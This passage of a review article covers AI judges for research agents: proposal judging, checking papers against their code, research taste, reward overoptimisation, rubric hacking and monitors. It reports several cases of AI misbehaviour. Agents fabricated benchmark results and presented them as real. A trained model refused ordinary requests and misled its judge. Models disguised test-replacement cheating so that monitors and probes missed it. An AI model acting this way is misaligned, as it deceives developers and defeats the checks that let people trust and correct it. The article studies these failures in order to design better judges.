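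With an ordinary prompt, the models approved 91.8% of the sound proposals but also 74.0% of the unsound ones. Ho and colleagues then told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. The table shows the average for all 12 models and the results for three of them, with $J$ calculated from the approval rates.

| Model | Prompt | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved | $J$ |
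|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 | Ordinary | 91.8% | 74.0% | 0.18 |
| | Strict | 36.2% | 19.9% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | Ordinary | 74.6% | 35.4% | 0.39 |
| | Strict | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Ordinary | 97.2% | 71.8% | 0.25 |
| | Strict | 66.4% | 27.8% | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ordinary | 99.4% | 98.0% | 0.01 |
| | Strict | 76.1% | 60.7% | 0.15 |

On average, the strict prompt made the models reject far more proposals without helping them distinguish sound proposals from unsound ones. A developer who noticed only the drop in false approvals would think the judge had improved. The effect also varied widely between models, as the prompt improved Claude Opus 4.6's judgments but made GPT-5.4 useless as a judge.

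The human reviewers had seen the results, so they may have marked down methods that only looked bad afterwards. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the same text the models saw. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound. However, only one researcher judged each proposal. The study also doesn't establish how well people do at this task, and some flaws may be very hard for anyone to see in a plan.

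The models do detect severe flaws. When Ho and colleagues changed 100 sound proposals so that the experiment no longer fitted the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77.0% to 1.0%. Access to the literature helped less. ScholarEval, which looks up related papers before scoring an idea, still approved 65.7% of unsound proposals at its most balanced setting.

A judge like this could keep a model in training from proposing nonsense. It would be much less useful for teaching the model to avoid subtle mistakes, such as an unfair comparison, because plans with such mistakes would usually pass.

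### Checking papers against their code

A judge that sees only a paper has to trust the numbers in it. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) measured how much this affects reviews. In its test, ResearchArena, three AI agents each made three attempts at each of 13 computer science topics, producing 117 papers. Claude Code ran on Opus 4.6, Codex on GPT-5.4 and Kimi Code on K2.5. The automated Stanford Agentic Reviewer scored each paper from its text alone. The three agents also reviewed every paper with access to its code, logs and results. Finally, two of the researchers inspected each paper and its files.

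| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from the paper alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that contradict their code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with false or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too little experimental evidence | 26% | 41% | 82% |

From the text alone, Claude Code's papers looked competitive with human work. Their average score of 5.45 fell between the tool's averages for rejected and accepted human papers from ICLR 2025, which were 5.34 and 5.59. But the tool separated those two groups poorly. Its averages differed by 0.25, while human reviewers' scores for the same papers differed by 1.52. Zhang and colleagues also read the tool's written reviews and labelled each as an acceptance or a rejection. The tool accepted 76% of the accepted human papers and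 52% of the rejected ones, a $J$ of 0.24.

The written verdicts were harsher on the agents than the scores were. The tool accepted only 41% of Claude Code's papers, a lower rate than for the rejected human papers, even though Claude Code's papers had a higher average score. Rewards could therefore be quite different depending on whether a developer used the tool's scores or its verdicts.

The researchers concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference. In one of the worst cases, Kimi Code wrote benchmark results directly into its program, then added random variation to them to produce the numbers for each run. The paper reported these numbers as real measurements, and a reader who saw only the paper could not have known otherwise.

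Newer models may invent less. The researchers also knew that agents had written the papers, which could have biased them, but they focused on things they could check in the files, such as whether a number in a table matches the results file. This leaves less room for bias than judging novelty would.

The reviewing agents also missed problems when they had the files. One paper by Claude Code, on compiler optimisation, claimed to cover 87 test programs, but its files supported only 20. The agents had instructions to check every number and to reject a paper whose results didn't match, but they gave this one an average score of 5.33. Only one of the 117 papers scored higher.

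The reviewing agents also differed in severity. Across all the papers, Codex gave an average score of 2.89, Claude Code 3.95 and Kimi Code 5.69. In training, subtracting the group's average would remove a constant difference like this, but not differences in how the agents ranked the papers. Codex rated its own papers above Claude Code's, while the other two agents rated Claude Code's higher. Codex may have been right, since its papers rarely contradicted their own results, but a developer would have to decide which reviewer to believe.

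*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) used a judge that averaged rubric-based scores from two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The study compared this judge with ten human experts on clarity, novelty, soundness, significance and overall quality. The judge's scores didn't differ significantly more from an expert's than two experts' scores differed from each other. This is weaker evidence for the judge than it sounds, because a small study can easily miss a real difference, and experts who disagree a lot set a low standard.

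The judge had access to the code and found that in eight of ten tasks, a coding agent had reported results from invented or placeholder data. The human experts mostly read the papers, so they caught only results that looked implausible, such as random guessing that scored 0.65 when it should have scored about 0.5. The agent usually invented results after its program had failed to run, and it sometimes did so despite instructions not to.

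Chen and colleagues suggest using their judge to train research agents, in which case the choice of judge model will matter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also powered the coding agent, scored the experiments clearly higher than Gemini did. Claude may simply be more lenient, but the result illustrates why *Autonomous Research Agents* recommends that the system making a claim never be the only one to accept it. That survey also found that only 38% of 24 research systems released the random seeds or execution records that an outside judge would need to repeat their work.

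Reading the files isn't always enough, so some newer tools also run the code. ReAgent, introduced in *Beyond the Text* (2026), looks for the code that should support a paper's claims, then runs the program to collect further evidence. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), agents reran published code and found that the paper on MMD-FUSE, a statistical method, states a value for one setting that its released program doesn't use. *From Prose to Properties* cautions that passing its tests doesn't certify a claim, partly because someone has to choose what to test.

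Checking whether claims match evidence is the most reliable part of grading a paper, but a model could learn to pass this check without doing good research. Codex's papers rarely contradicted their results, partly because Codex ran small pilot studies and described them as such. Both kinds of automated reviewer in ResearchArena gave credit for honesty about negative results, which Zhang and colleagues say human reviewers wouldn't count as a strength. If the reward depended only on this check, a model could get the maximum by running one tiny experiment and reporting it accurately. A developer could use the check to give zero reward to papers with invented results, but would still need another judge to rank the rest.

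## Judging which research ideas are worth pursuing

Researchers can report their results honestly, use a sound method and still answer a question that didn't matter. Avoiding this takes research taste, which has two parts. Strategic taste means choosing the right problem, for example deciding whether to work on faster pretraining or on detecting when a model lies. Tactical taste means choosing how to approach it, for example deciding which experiment to run first.

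Tactical taste is easier to test than strategic taste because a fixed problem can come with a score. Foster and colleagues could check their judge's choices by running the programs it chose between, and TasteVal measures how efficiently a model's experiments reach an expert's score on a fixed problem. Two projects with different goals have no common score, so to train or test a judge of strategic taste, a developer needs pairs of ideas and another way to decide which idea in each pair is better. The developer could use citations, expert preferences, or what happened after somebody carried out the ideas.

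### Citations

Citation counts already exist for millions of papers. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used them to train a judge of ideas, then used the judge to train a model that proposes ideas. They define the potential impact of a paper $p$ as

$$I(p) = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}[c_t(p)]$$

where $c_t(p)$ is the number of new citations the paper receives in year $t$ and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an expected value. Nobody can observe an infinite future, so in practice they compared the citations that papers had received so far.

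The dataset has 696,758 pairs of papers, drawn from 2.1 million preprints published up to 2024. Both papers in a pair came from the same field and about the same time, but one had many more citations. The judge reads the two titles and abstracts, reasons about them and predicts which paper has more citations. During training, it received a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows the accuracy of one judge, built on Qwen3-30B, before and after this training.

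| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers from the same period as the training data | 66.3% | 80.6% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.6% | 78.2% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 45.0% | 71.2% |
| Review scores at ICLR | 76.8% | 87.7% |

These scores count only answers that were right in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. On the first test, Gemini 3 Pro was the best untrained model, with 75.7%. For the smallest judges, much of the improvement came from learning to answer consistently. One with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 7.0% to 72.1%. Its initial score was so far below 25% that it had probably been choosing mostly by position.

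The result on review scores is the best evidence that the judge learned more than how to predict popularity, though reviewers may also like popular topics. All of these tests used abstracts of finished papers, which often include results. A judge of proposals wouldn't have that information, so it would probably be less accurate.

Citation counts may also favor papers on crowded topics, because more people are available to cite them. Comparing papers from the same field removes only part of this effect, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their field categories are coarse. In one example, their judge compared a reinforcement learning algorithm with a method for generating training data. It correctly chose the algorithm, partly by considering each topic's relevance and "citation momentum". That is a sensible way to predict citations, but a model rewarded by this judge would learn to propose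 work on crowded topics. Tong and colleagues also note that some important papers receive few citations at first, and a judge trained on early counts would learn to rate such papers poorly.

The model that proposes ideas, called Scientific Thinker, reads the title and abstract of a recent, highly cited paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. It writes $G$ ideas for each paper, and a 4-billion-parameter version of the judge compares every pair of them. Each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

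$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s_{ij}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is 1 if idea $i$ beats idea $j$ and 0 otherwise. After training on 4,000 papers, the larger of two proposers beat its untrained version on 81.5% of 200 test papers. Against the ideas of three leading models, its average win rate rose from 30.3% to 54.2%.

However, the judges in these contests were also language models. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro voted on which idea had more potential impact, and in the second comparison their own ideas were among those judged. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has carried out the ideas.

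In a control experiment, they trained another proposer with an ordinary language model as the judge, one that hadn't been trained on citations. This proposer still beat the untrained version 73.0% of the time, so most of the measured improvement didn't depend on citations. The proposer may have learned to write ideas with more impact, or ideas that sound impressive to language models, and grading by other language models can't show which. Having experts rate a sample of the ideas could help separate these explanations, as expert ratings did for the papers that CycleResearcher's judge had overrated.

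The work a research community does next is a more direct record of what it values. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave language models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and collected more than 90,000 proposals from them. They compared these proposals with papers that the same communities published in 2026. A language model split each proposal and paper into contribution type, problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and a judge checked which parts matched. Rarer kinds of match counted for more.

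The models' proposals matched the 2026 papers only 18% as well as those papers matched one another. Even the papers matched one another poorly, because two papers in one area rarely share an approach or a plan. The models matched human papers far more often on problems and motivations than on approaches and plans. By this measure, their tactical taste is weaker than their strategic taste, although strategic taste is harder to score.

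In a blinded review, experts gave their lowest ratings to the proposals whose ideas matched no human paper, so most of these were probably weak. However, the experts may share their community's blind spots, and some of the ideas could have been ahead of their time. Rewarding a model for matching next year's papers would also teach it to propose what people were about to do anyway.

### Expert preference

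Asking experts avoids the wait for citations, and experts can value work on a topic that few people study. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether language models can predict which AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. They started from 93 human-written proposals for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that might have motivated those proposals, then wrote new proposals to address those questions.

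Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored 135 of the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone, then again after discussing it with a partner. A pair of proposals entered the test only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference was treated as the correct answer. Limiting how often any proposal could appear left 92 pairs.

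Baig and colleagues estimated how well people would do on these pairs from the scores of researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the researcher who set the answer. These researchers' scores matched the answer 77% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 60%, and 18 other models scored between 41% and 59%, which is within the range expected from guessing. The test didn't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1.

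Even the 60% is weak evidence of skill. If 19 models had guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would be expected to score about 60%. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% with more reasoning, which is some evidence that it wasn't just lucky. But small changes to the test had large effects. The main test asked models to predict a particular researcher's scores, and when the prompt asked for the models' own opinions instead, Claude Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%.

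Baig and colleagues found two biases that help explain the low scores. The first is position bias. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed the stated probabilities by an average of 4 to 25 percentage points, depending on the model. The models that changed most tended to be less accurate, even though the final score averaged both orders. A developer can also average both orders in training, but every comparison then takes two calls to the judge.

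The second bias is harder to remove. When two proposals answered the same question, models often chose the one that answered it more directly, although they were told to judge the quality of the idea. Directness was the main reason in 42% of their explanations for these pairs, compared with 5% when the proposals answered different questions. Hiding the question from five leading models raised their accuracy on these pairs by an average of 17 points.

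This bias could seriously harm training, because GRPO compares attempts at the same task. When Fable 5 could see the questions, it was right on 69% of pairs from different questions but only 31% of pairs from the same question. A judge that did this badly within a group would train the model in the wrong direction. There were only 18 same-question pairs, so the exact figure means little, but 16 of the 19 models scored below 50% on them. The researchers agreed with the answers on 82% of these pairs, so they weren't especially hard for people.

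Baig and colleagues also had five models compare the proposals separately on importance and novelty. The models' overall choices closely followed their importance comparisons, which hardly predicted the researchers' preferences. Their novelty comparisons predicted the researchers' preferences better, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.51, but had almost no relation to the models' overall choices. A developer might therefore get a better judge by giving more weight to the model's novelty comparisons. This would need testing on new proposals, since the pattern comes from the same 92 pairs.

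Seeing examples of researchers' past scores helped some models and hurt others. Kimi K3 rose from 59% to 66%, while Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as noting which techniques a researcher tended to like. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers, so a model could improve its score a lot by learning that person's habits.

### What disagreement between experts means for a judge

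The 77% figure is for clear cases. Two researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time before discussion and without any filter for confidence, hardly more than chance. Agreement was 68% among strongly confident judgements after discussion, but fewer than a fifth of the comparisons made after discussion met that standard. Discussion didn't help without the confidence filter, as agreement across all confidence levels was 49% afterwards. Filtering for confidence before discussion helped only a little, raising agreement to 59%.

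A simple model shows what this means for training. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability $q$. Two researchers then agree with probability

$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \quad\text{so}\quad q = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

The errors in such labels are random, so they average out if the developer collects enough labels. As a rule of thumb, the developer needs $1/(2a-1)$ times as many labels as if they were error-free.

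| Source of the labels | Agreement | Implied accuracy of one researcher | Labels required, relative to error-free ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety proposals, first impressions | 53% | 62% | 17 times |
| Conference reviews, from the study of 46 conferences | 61% | 73% | 4.5 times |
| Safety proposals, strongly confident after discussion | 68% | 80% | 2.8 times |
| The final TASTE pairs | 77% | 87% | 1.9 times |

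Testing a judge against first impressions is also difficult. A perfect judge would match them only 62% of the time, and a judge that was right on 70% of pairs would match them about 55% of the time, so a developer would need hundreds of comparisons to tell the two judges apart. A judge can in principle become more accurate than the people who labelled its training data, because it averages over their errors, but a test on a small number of their opinions couldn't show this.

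The model's assumptions are generous. A figure of 53% from a few hundred comparisons could occur with no real agreement, in which case even a huge number of labels would be useless. The model also assumes that every disagreement is a mistake. Baig and colleagues had a language model sort 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by cause. About 37% came from misreading a proposal, confusing text, ambiguity about the question or ignorance of earlier work. Clearer proposals and better-informed researchers could prevent many of these. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and experiments could settle some of those.

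But 21% came from researchers giving different weights to importance, novelty and feasibility. More data can't remove this kind of disagreement, because neither researcher has made an error. A judge trained on all their preferences would learn an average of their priorities, and a model trained on that judge would propose less of the work that only a minority values. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) instead describes a model's taste without grading it, by recording which of two plausible directions the model chooses for the same project. That could help a developer choose between models with different priorities, but it doesn't provide a reward for training.

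Experts can also agree and be wrong. Averaging their opinions doesn't remove an error that most of them share, and finding such an error takes other evidence.

### Later results

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports what looks like a shared error of this kind. Si and colleagues randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea about language models to carry out. An agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about it. They could change details such as the dataset but not the central method. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from scored the papers, and Si and colleagues compared these scores with those experts had given the ideas alone.

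| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before execution, the model's ideas scored clearly higher than the human ideas on every measure. After execution, they averaged lower, although with 43 projects this difference could be chance. The model's scores fell more than the human scores did, and the difference between the two declines is statistically significant on all four measures. Scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, and for the model's ideas the correlation on excitement was negative.

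Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now old, and newer models may write ideas that hold up better. People also spent less time carrying out the model's ideas, an average of 94 hours compared with 113 for the other group, though reviewers rated code quality the same in both groups. Even so, a judge that perfectly predicted what experts in this study thought of the ideas before anyone carried them out would have favoured the model's ideas, and training on its judgments would have produced more ideas that experts overrated. More labels of the same kind would have made the judge more confident without correcting this error.

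*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested whether newer models can choose well among their own experiments. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, each read seven recent papers on language processing, once as a single agent and once as a team of agents. They proposed five small experiments from each paper, stated what result would count as a success for each experiment, estimated the probability of that result, and then ranked the five. Separate agents attempted all 415 experiments, including the ones ranked last, and got results for 412. Three language models then judged whether each experiment was valid and how valuable it was.

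Attempting every experiment is the study's main strength, because it shows what a researcher would have missed by following the ranking. The agent's top-ranked experiment was the one the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment the agent had written down first did about as well. The ranking's advantage was 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval -8 to 15), and the two experiments were the same in 47% of cases. A new copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five descriptions, also chose about as well as the agent that had designed the experiments.

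The agents tended to list obvious, safe experiments first. Of the experiments in first place, 61% appeared on lists of obvious follow-ups that the models had made separately, compared with 35% of those in fifth place. The agents' first choices also succeeded more often than their last choices (47% compared with 29%). When models acted as outside judges, they ranked a non-obvious experiment that went beyond the original paper first less often than random picking would have. Training a model with such judges would probably teach it to propose fewer of these experiments.

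Kanke measured forecasting as a separate skill, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better. The agents scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecast based only on the success rate of the other experiments. They could therefore predict results to some extent, but Kanke did not show that they chose better experiments.

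If training rewarded successful experiments, a model could earn more reward by setting lower thresholds, because it would decide what counts as success. On one paper, four agents or teams tested the same claim, and three reviewing models judged that all four results supported it. Three of the four had required a difference of 5 percentage points and succeeded, while the fourth had required 8 and failed. The model would also lose reward for useful failures. The reviewers judged that half of the valid experiments that failed still provided clear evidence, mostly against the hypothesis.

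Kanke had no human comparison, and all the ratings of value came from language models. The auditors had seen the results and tended to prefer experiments that had succeeded, so their ratings may favour safe choices as well. The agents also knew that every experiment would run. They might have thought harder about the ranking if it had determined how a limited budget was spent.

Results correct some mistakes that experts make when they read only a proposal, as happened in the study by Si and colleagues, although someone still has to judge how much a result matters. Ordinary research records are a poor source of such results because researchers mostly carry out the ideas they already like. Foster and colleagues had a version of this problem when they tested their judge on old projects. They counted a program as better if it eventually led to a better program, which gives credit to ideas that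 start slowly. But the agent in those projects had made more attempts to improve programs with good early scores, so those programs had more chances to lead to something better.

Running every idea avoids this bias but is affordable only for small experiments. In Kanke's study, each set of five experiments cost about $15 for a single agent and $24 for a team, including proposing them. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus for each project, and $50 for each of four or five reviews, or roughly $2,900 per idea before computing costs. At that price, testing the 25,000 or so proposals that LM2LM's judge scored would cost more than $70 million.

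## What happens when a model is trained against its judge

Carrying out every idea a model proposes during training is impractical, so most rewards for open-ended research will have to come from judges that are sometimes wrong. Developers usually decide whether such a judge is good enough by measuring its accuracy on existing work, such as past papers or finished experiments. A judge can do well on that test and still ruin a training run, because training changes the work the judge has to grade.

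### Selecting high scorers and training for high scores

Suppose a judge's score $s$ is the true quality of a piece of work, $q$, plus an error, $e$:

$$s = q + e$$

Suppose also that quality and error both follow normal distributions, that the error averages zero, and that it has nothing to do with quality. Then the expected true advantage of an item over the average is

$$\mathbb{E}[q - \bar{q} \mid s] = (s - \bar{s}) \times \frac{\text{var}(q)}{\text{var}(q) + \text{var}(e)}$$

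If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so an item that scores 3 points above the mean is, on average, only 1.5 points better than the mean. The other 1.5 points are error in the item's favour.

Selecting the highest-scoring items therefore loses half of the apparent gain, but it still helps. The highest-scoring of 1,000 items will on average be better than the highest-scoring of 10, even though the judge overrates it by more. If these assumptions always held, stronger selection would never lower true quality.

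Selection takes papers as they are, whereas training makes any habit that raises the score more common, whether the habit improves the work or only increases the judge's error. For example, claiming more than the evidence supports might raise a paper's score by 1.5 points but lower its true quality by 0.5. If training increases the share of papers with this habit from 5% to 80%, the average score rises by about 1.1 points while average quality falls by about 0.4. The errors no longer average out, because the judge makes the same error on most of the papers. Retesting the judge on the original papers, where the habit was rare, would give the same accuracy as before, because the judge hasn't changed.

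### How far training can go

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They needed far more labels than people could provide, so they used a learned "gold" judge in place of human opinion. They trained other judges on its labels, then optimised a language model against those judges. As they did so, the model's score from the gold judge rose at first, then fell.

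Their formula for reinforcement learning uses a distance $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's outputs have moved from the original model's. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the change in the gold score as

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the judge's size and the amount of data it learned from. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. At about 2.7 times that distance, the model is no better than before training, and beyond it the model is worse. The 2024 paper found that the formula also fits methods that learn directly from pairs of better and worse answers, with no separate judge. Removing the judge therefore doesn't remove the problem.

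Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more data would help. A judge with 70 billion parameters labelled between 600 and 300,000 pairs of answers, and smaller judges learned from these labels. The researchers then had each small judge pick the best of up to 8,192 answers, and used the gold judge to find where true quality peaked. The largest gain grew roughly in proportion to

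$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of labelled pairs and $K$ is the KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further optimisation mostly exploits the judge's errors. Increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 multiplies $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 1.4. For the smallest judge, a plain logarithm fits almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but either version means rapidly diminishing returns. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so full reinforcement learning could behave differently.

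### Language models as judges

A large language model that reasons about an answer might be harder to fool than these learned scorers. Liu, Yu and colleagues at Yale and Meta (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general instructions, where no program can check the answers. They used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores, and then trained three other language models against those judges. The table shows how well some of the judges agreed with the gold judge before the three models were trained against them (100 is perfect agreement) and what happened in that training.

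| Judge | Agreement | Result of training against it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Gold score fell |
| The same, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Reward hacking, poor gold score |
| 8 billion, reasoning without the gold judge's examples | 86.0 | Reward hacking, poor gold score |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.3 | High gold score |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 85.9 | High gold score |

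Every model trained against a judge that didn't reason ended up reward hacking. Larger judges delayed this but didn't prevent it. A penalty for moving too far from the original model didn't prevent it either. A judge's agreement on the fixed test was a poor predictor of how well it would work in training, since the judge with the highest agreement in the table failed and the one with the lowest seemed to succeed.

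But the apparent successes were also reward hacking. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found that it consistently refused ordinary requests, then added text that misled the judge about the rules and the quality of the response. The gold judge still gave these outputs high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the tactic. The outputs also fooled GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, a benchmark that GPT-4.1 judges, the Llama model scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2%.

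The gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 updates, then much faster, which suggests the models took that long to find the tactic. A developer who tested the judge for a few hundred updates might have concluded it was safe.

### Hacking the judge and hacking the rubric

A judge with a rubric can credit a criterion that an answer doesn't meet. It can also apply every criterion correctly and still reward a bad answer if the rubric leaves out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) separated these problems by training a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge. A panel of three leading models graded the same answers but had no influence on training.

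Every 25 updates, the researchers found the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated what share of them, weighted by importance, all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
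| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28% |

In medicine, a judge was right about 83% of criteria before a model was trained against it, but most of the new credit it gave late in training was wrong. The stronger judge's error rate was much lower and didn't rise.

Even with the stronger judge, the medical model learned to exploit the rubrics. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. It is easier to list the facts that belong in an answer than all the ways it could mislead, and in a sample of the rubrics, about 90% of the weight was for things an answer should contain and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted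 content.

Rubrics for research may have the same weakness. Goel and colleagues used rubrics to train a model to write research plans. Experts found its plans sounder than the untrained model's, but less clear and less feasible.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted biases in the reward to see when a model would start exploiting them. Each bias added 0.5 to an ordinary rubric score whenever an answer had a certain irrelevant feature, such as self-praise or a particular format. With four biases and two sets of tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model exploited the bias in six of the eight settings, starting between updates 68 and 478. On HealthBench, a medical test, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

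The model tended to take longer to find a bias when good answers rarely had the rewarded feature. If the same holds for research judges, a bias toward long reference lists would probably be exploited sooner than a bias toward something that good papers avoid. The researchers suspect that in the two settings where no hacking appeared, the model produced the feature too rarely to discover the bonus.

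### Predicting which flaw a model will find

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this idea into a prediction. A model can only learn to exploit a flaw if it sometimes produces the bad answer and the judge sometimes passes it. The expected number of rewarded bad answers of one kind in each update is

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts in the update, $p$ is the share that contain this kind of bad answer, and $f$ is how often the judge passes it. Their updates had 256 attempts. A bad answer that the model gives 2% of the time and the judge passes 60% of the time would earn about 3.1 rewards per update. One that the model gives 0.3% of the time and the judge passes 90% of the time would earn about 0.7. The first should win, although the judge is more vulnerable to the second.

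The model exploited a flaw in its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used mathematics problems and seven judges. The first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-positive rate in only six. The judge's overall accuracy was again a poor predictor of failure. On hard problems, a judge with 97.9% accuracy failed in all three runs, while a related judge with 93.3% accuracy failed in one.

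All of the exploitation occurred on hard problems. When a model rarely succeeds honestly, a bad answer that passes the judge may be the only rewarded attempt in its group, and GRPO then reinforces it strongly. Open-ended research is hard for current models, so a model trained against a research judge would often be in this position.

The prediction comes from only one 1.5-billion-parameter model and 14 known kinds of bad answer. The model produced these answers so rarely that the researchers had to add them to its earlier training data. In control runs without these additions, no exploitation occurred within 300 updates. But research agents already make some mistakes often. Many papers in ResearchArena contradicted their own results, so a judge that passed such papers would often reward this mistake during training.

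Fixing the flaw with the highest exposure may not help much, either. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the flaw that a model had exploited first, the model exploited another instead, starting only 10 or 20 updates later.

### How well the remedies work

One remedy is to train a critic alongside the model. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic chooses the criterion each output is most likely to fail, and an external check decides whether it does. The critic keeps learning, so the model can't keep relying on the same weakness in it. On factual writing and programming, the method did better than competing methods and needed much less checking. But it still depends on the external check. A critic could point out that a paper's comparison looks unfair, but someone might have to rerun the experiment to find out whether it is.

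Some remedies change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes how to measure hacking in this kind of training. Its remedy, as *RubricArmor* (2026) explains, is to leave out some criteria at random in each update so that the model never optimises against the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* instead repairs the rubric before training. Repair looks more promising for the problem that Mahmoud and colleagues found, because leaving out criteria can't help with a quality that no criterion mentions.

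Developers can also add a monitor, a separate system that looks for cheating and lowers the reward when it finds some. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested this on programming problems where a 4-billion-parameter model could replace the tests meant to check its code. The monitors were language models and probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activity. Most runs still ended in reward hacking when either kind of monitor applied a simple penalty. The model learned to add explanations that made the cheating look legitimate, and its internal activity shifted so that the probe missed the cheating.

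Simulated monitors with random errors worked as well or better, even when they were only 70% accurate. When errors are random, the outcome depends on whether cheating still scores higher on average than an honest attempt. With a simulated monitor that was 90% accurate, cheating would score about 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25.

Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking, but in the most extreme setting, 40% of runs ended up producing almost only wrong answers. On two other tasks, the researchers got better results by combining more sensitive monitors, easier problems, and a more capable language model as the monitor. With probes, they discarded suspicious attempts instead of penalising them.

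| Task and type of cheating | Monitor | Fall in hacking rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice, agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis | Probe | 22.4 |
| | Language model | 23.2 |
| Biographies, inventing facts | Probe | 9 |
| | Language model | 86.2 |

Both medical monitors reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and the language model did the same for biographies. These are large effects, but the researchers knew in advance what kind of cheating to expect and could measure it. A developer training a model to do research would often have neither advantage.

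Another option is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several judges. If five judges made independent errors, averaging their scores would cut the error variance to a fifth. In the example with equal variances, a 3-point lead would then be worth 2.5 points instead of 1.5. If the correlation between any two judges' errors were 0.5, the lead would be worth 1.9 points, and adding more judges could never raise it above 2.

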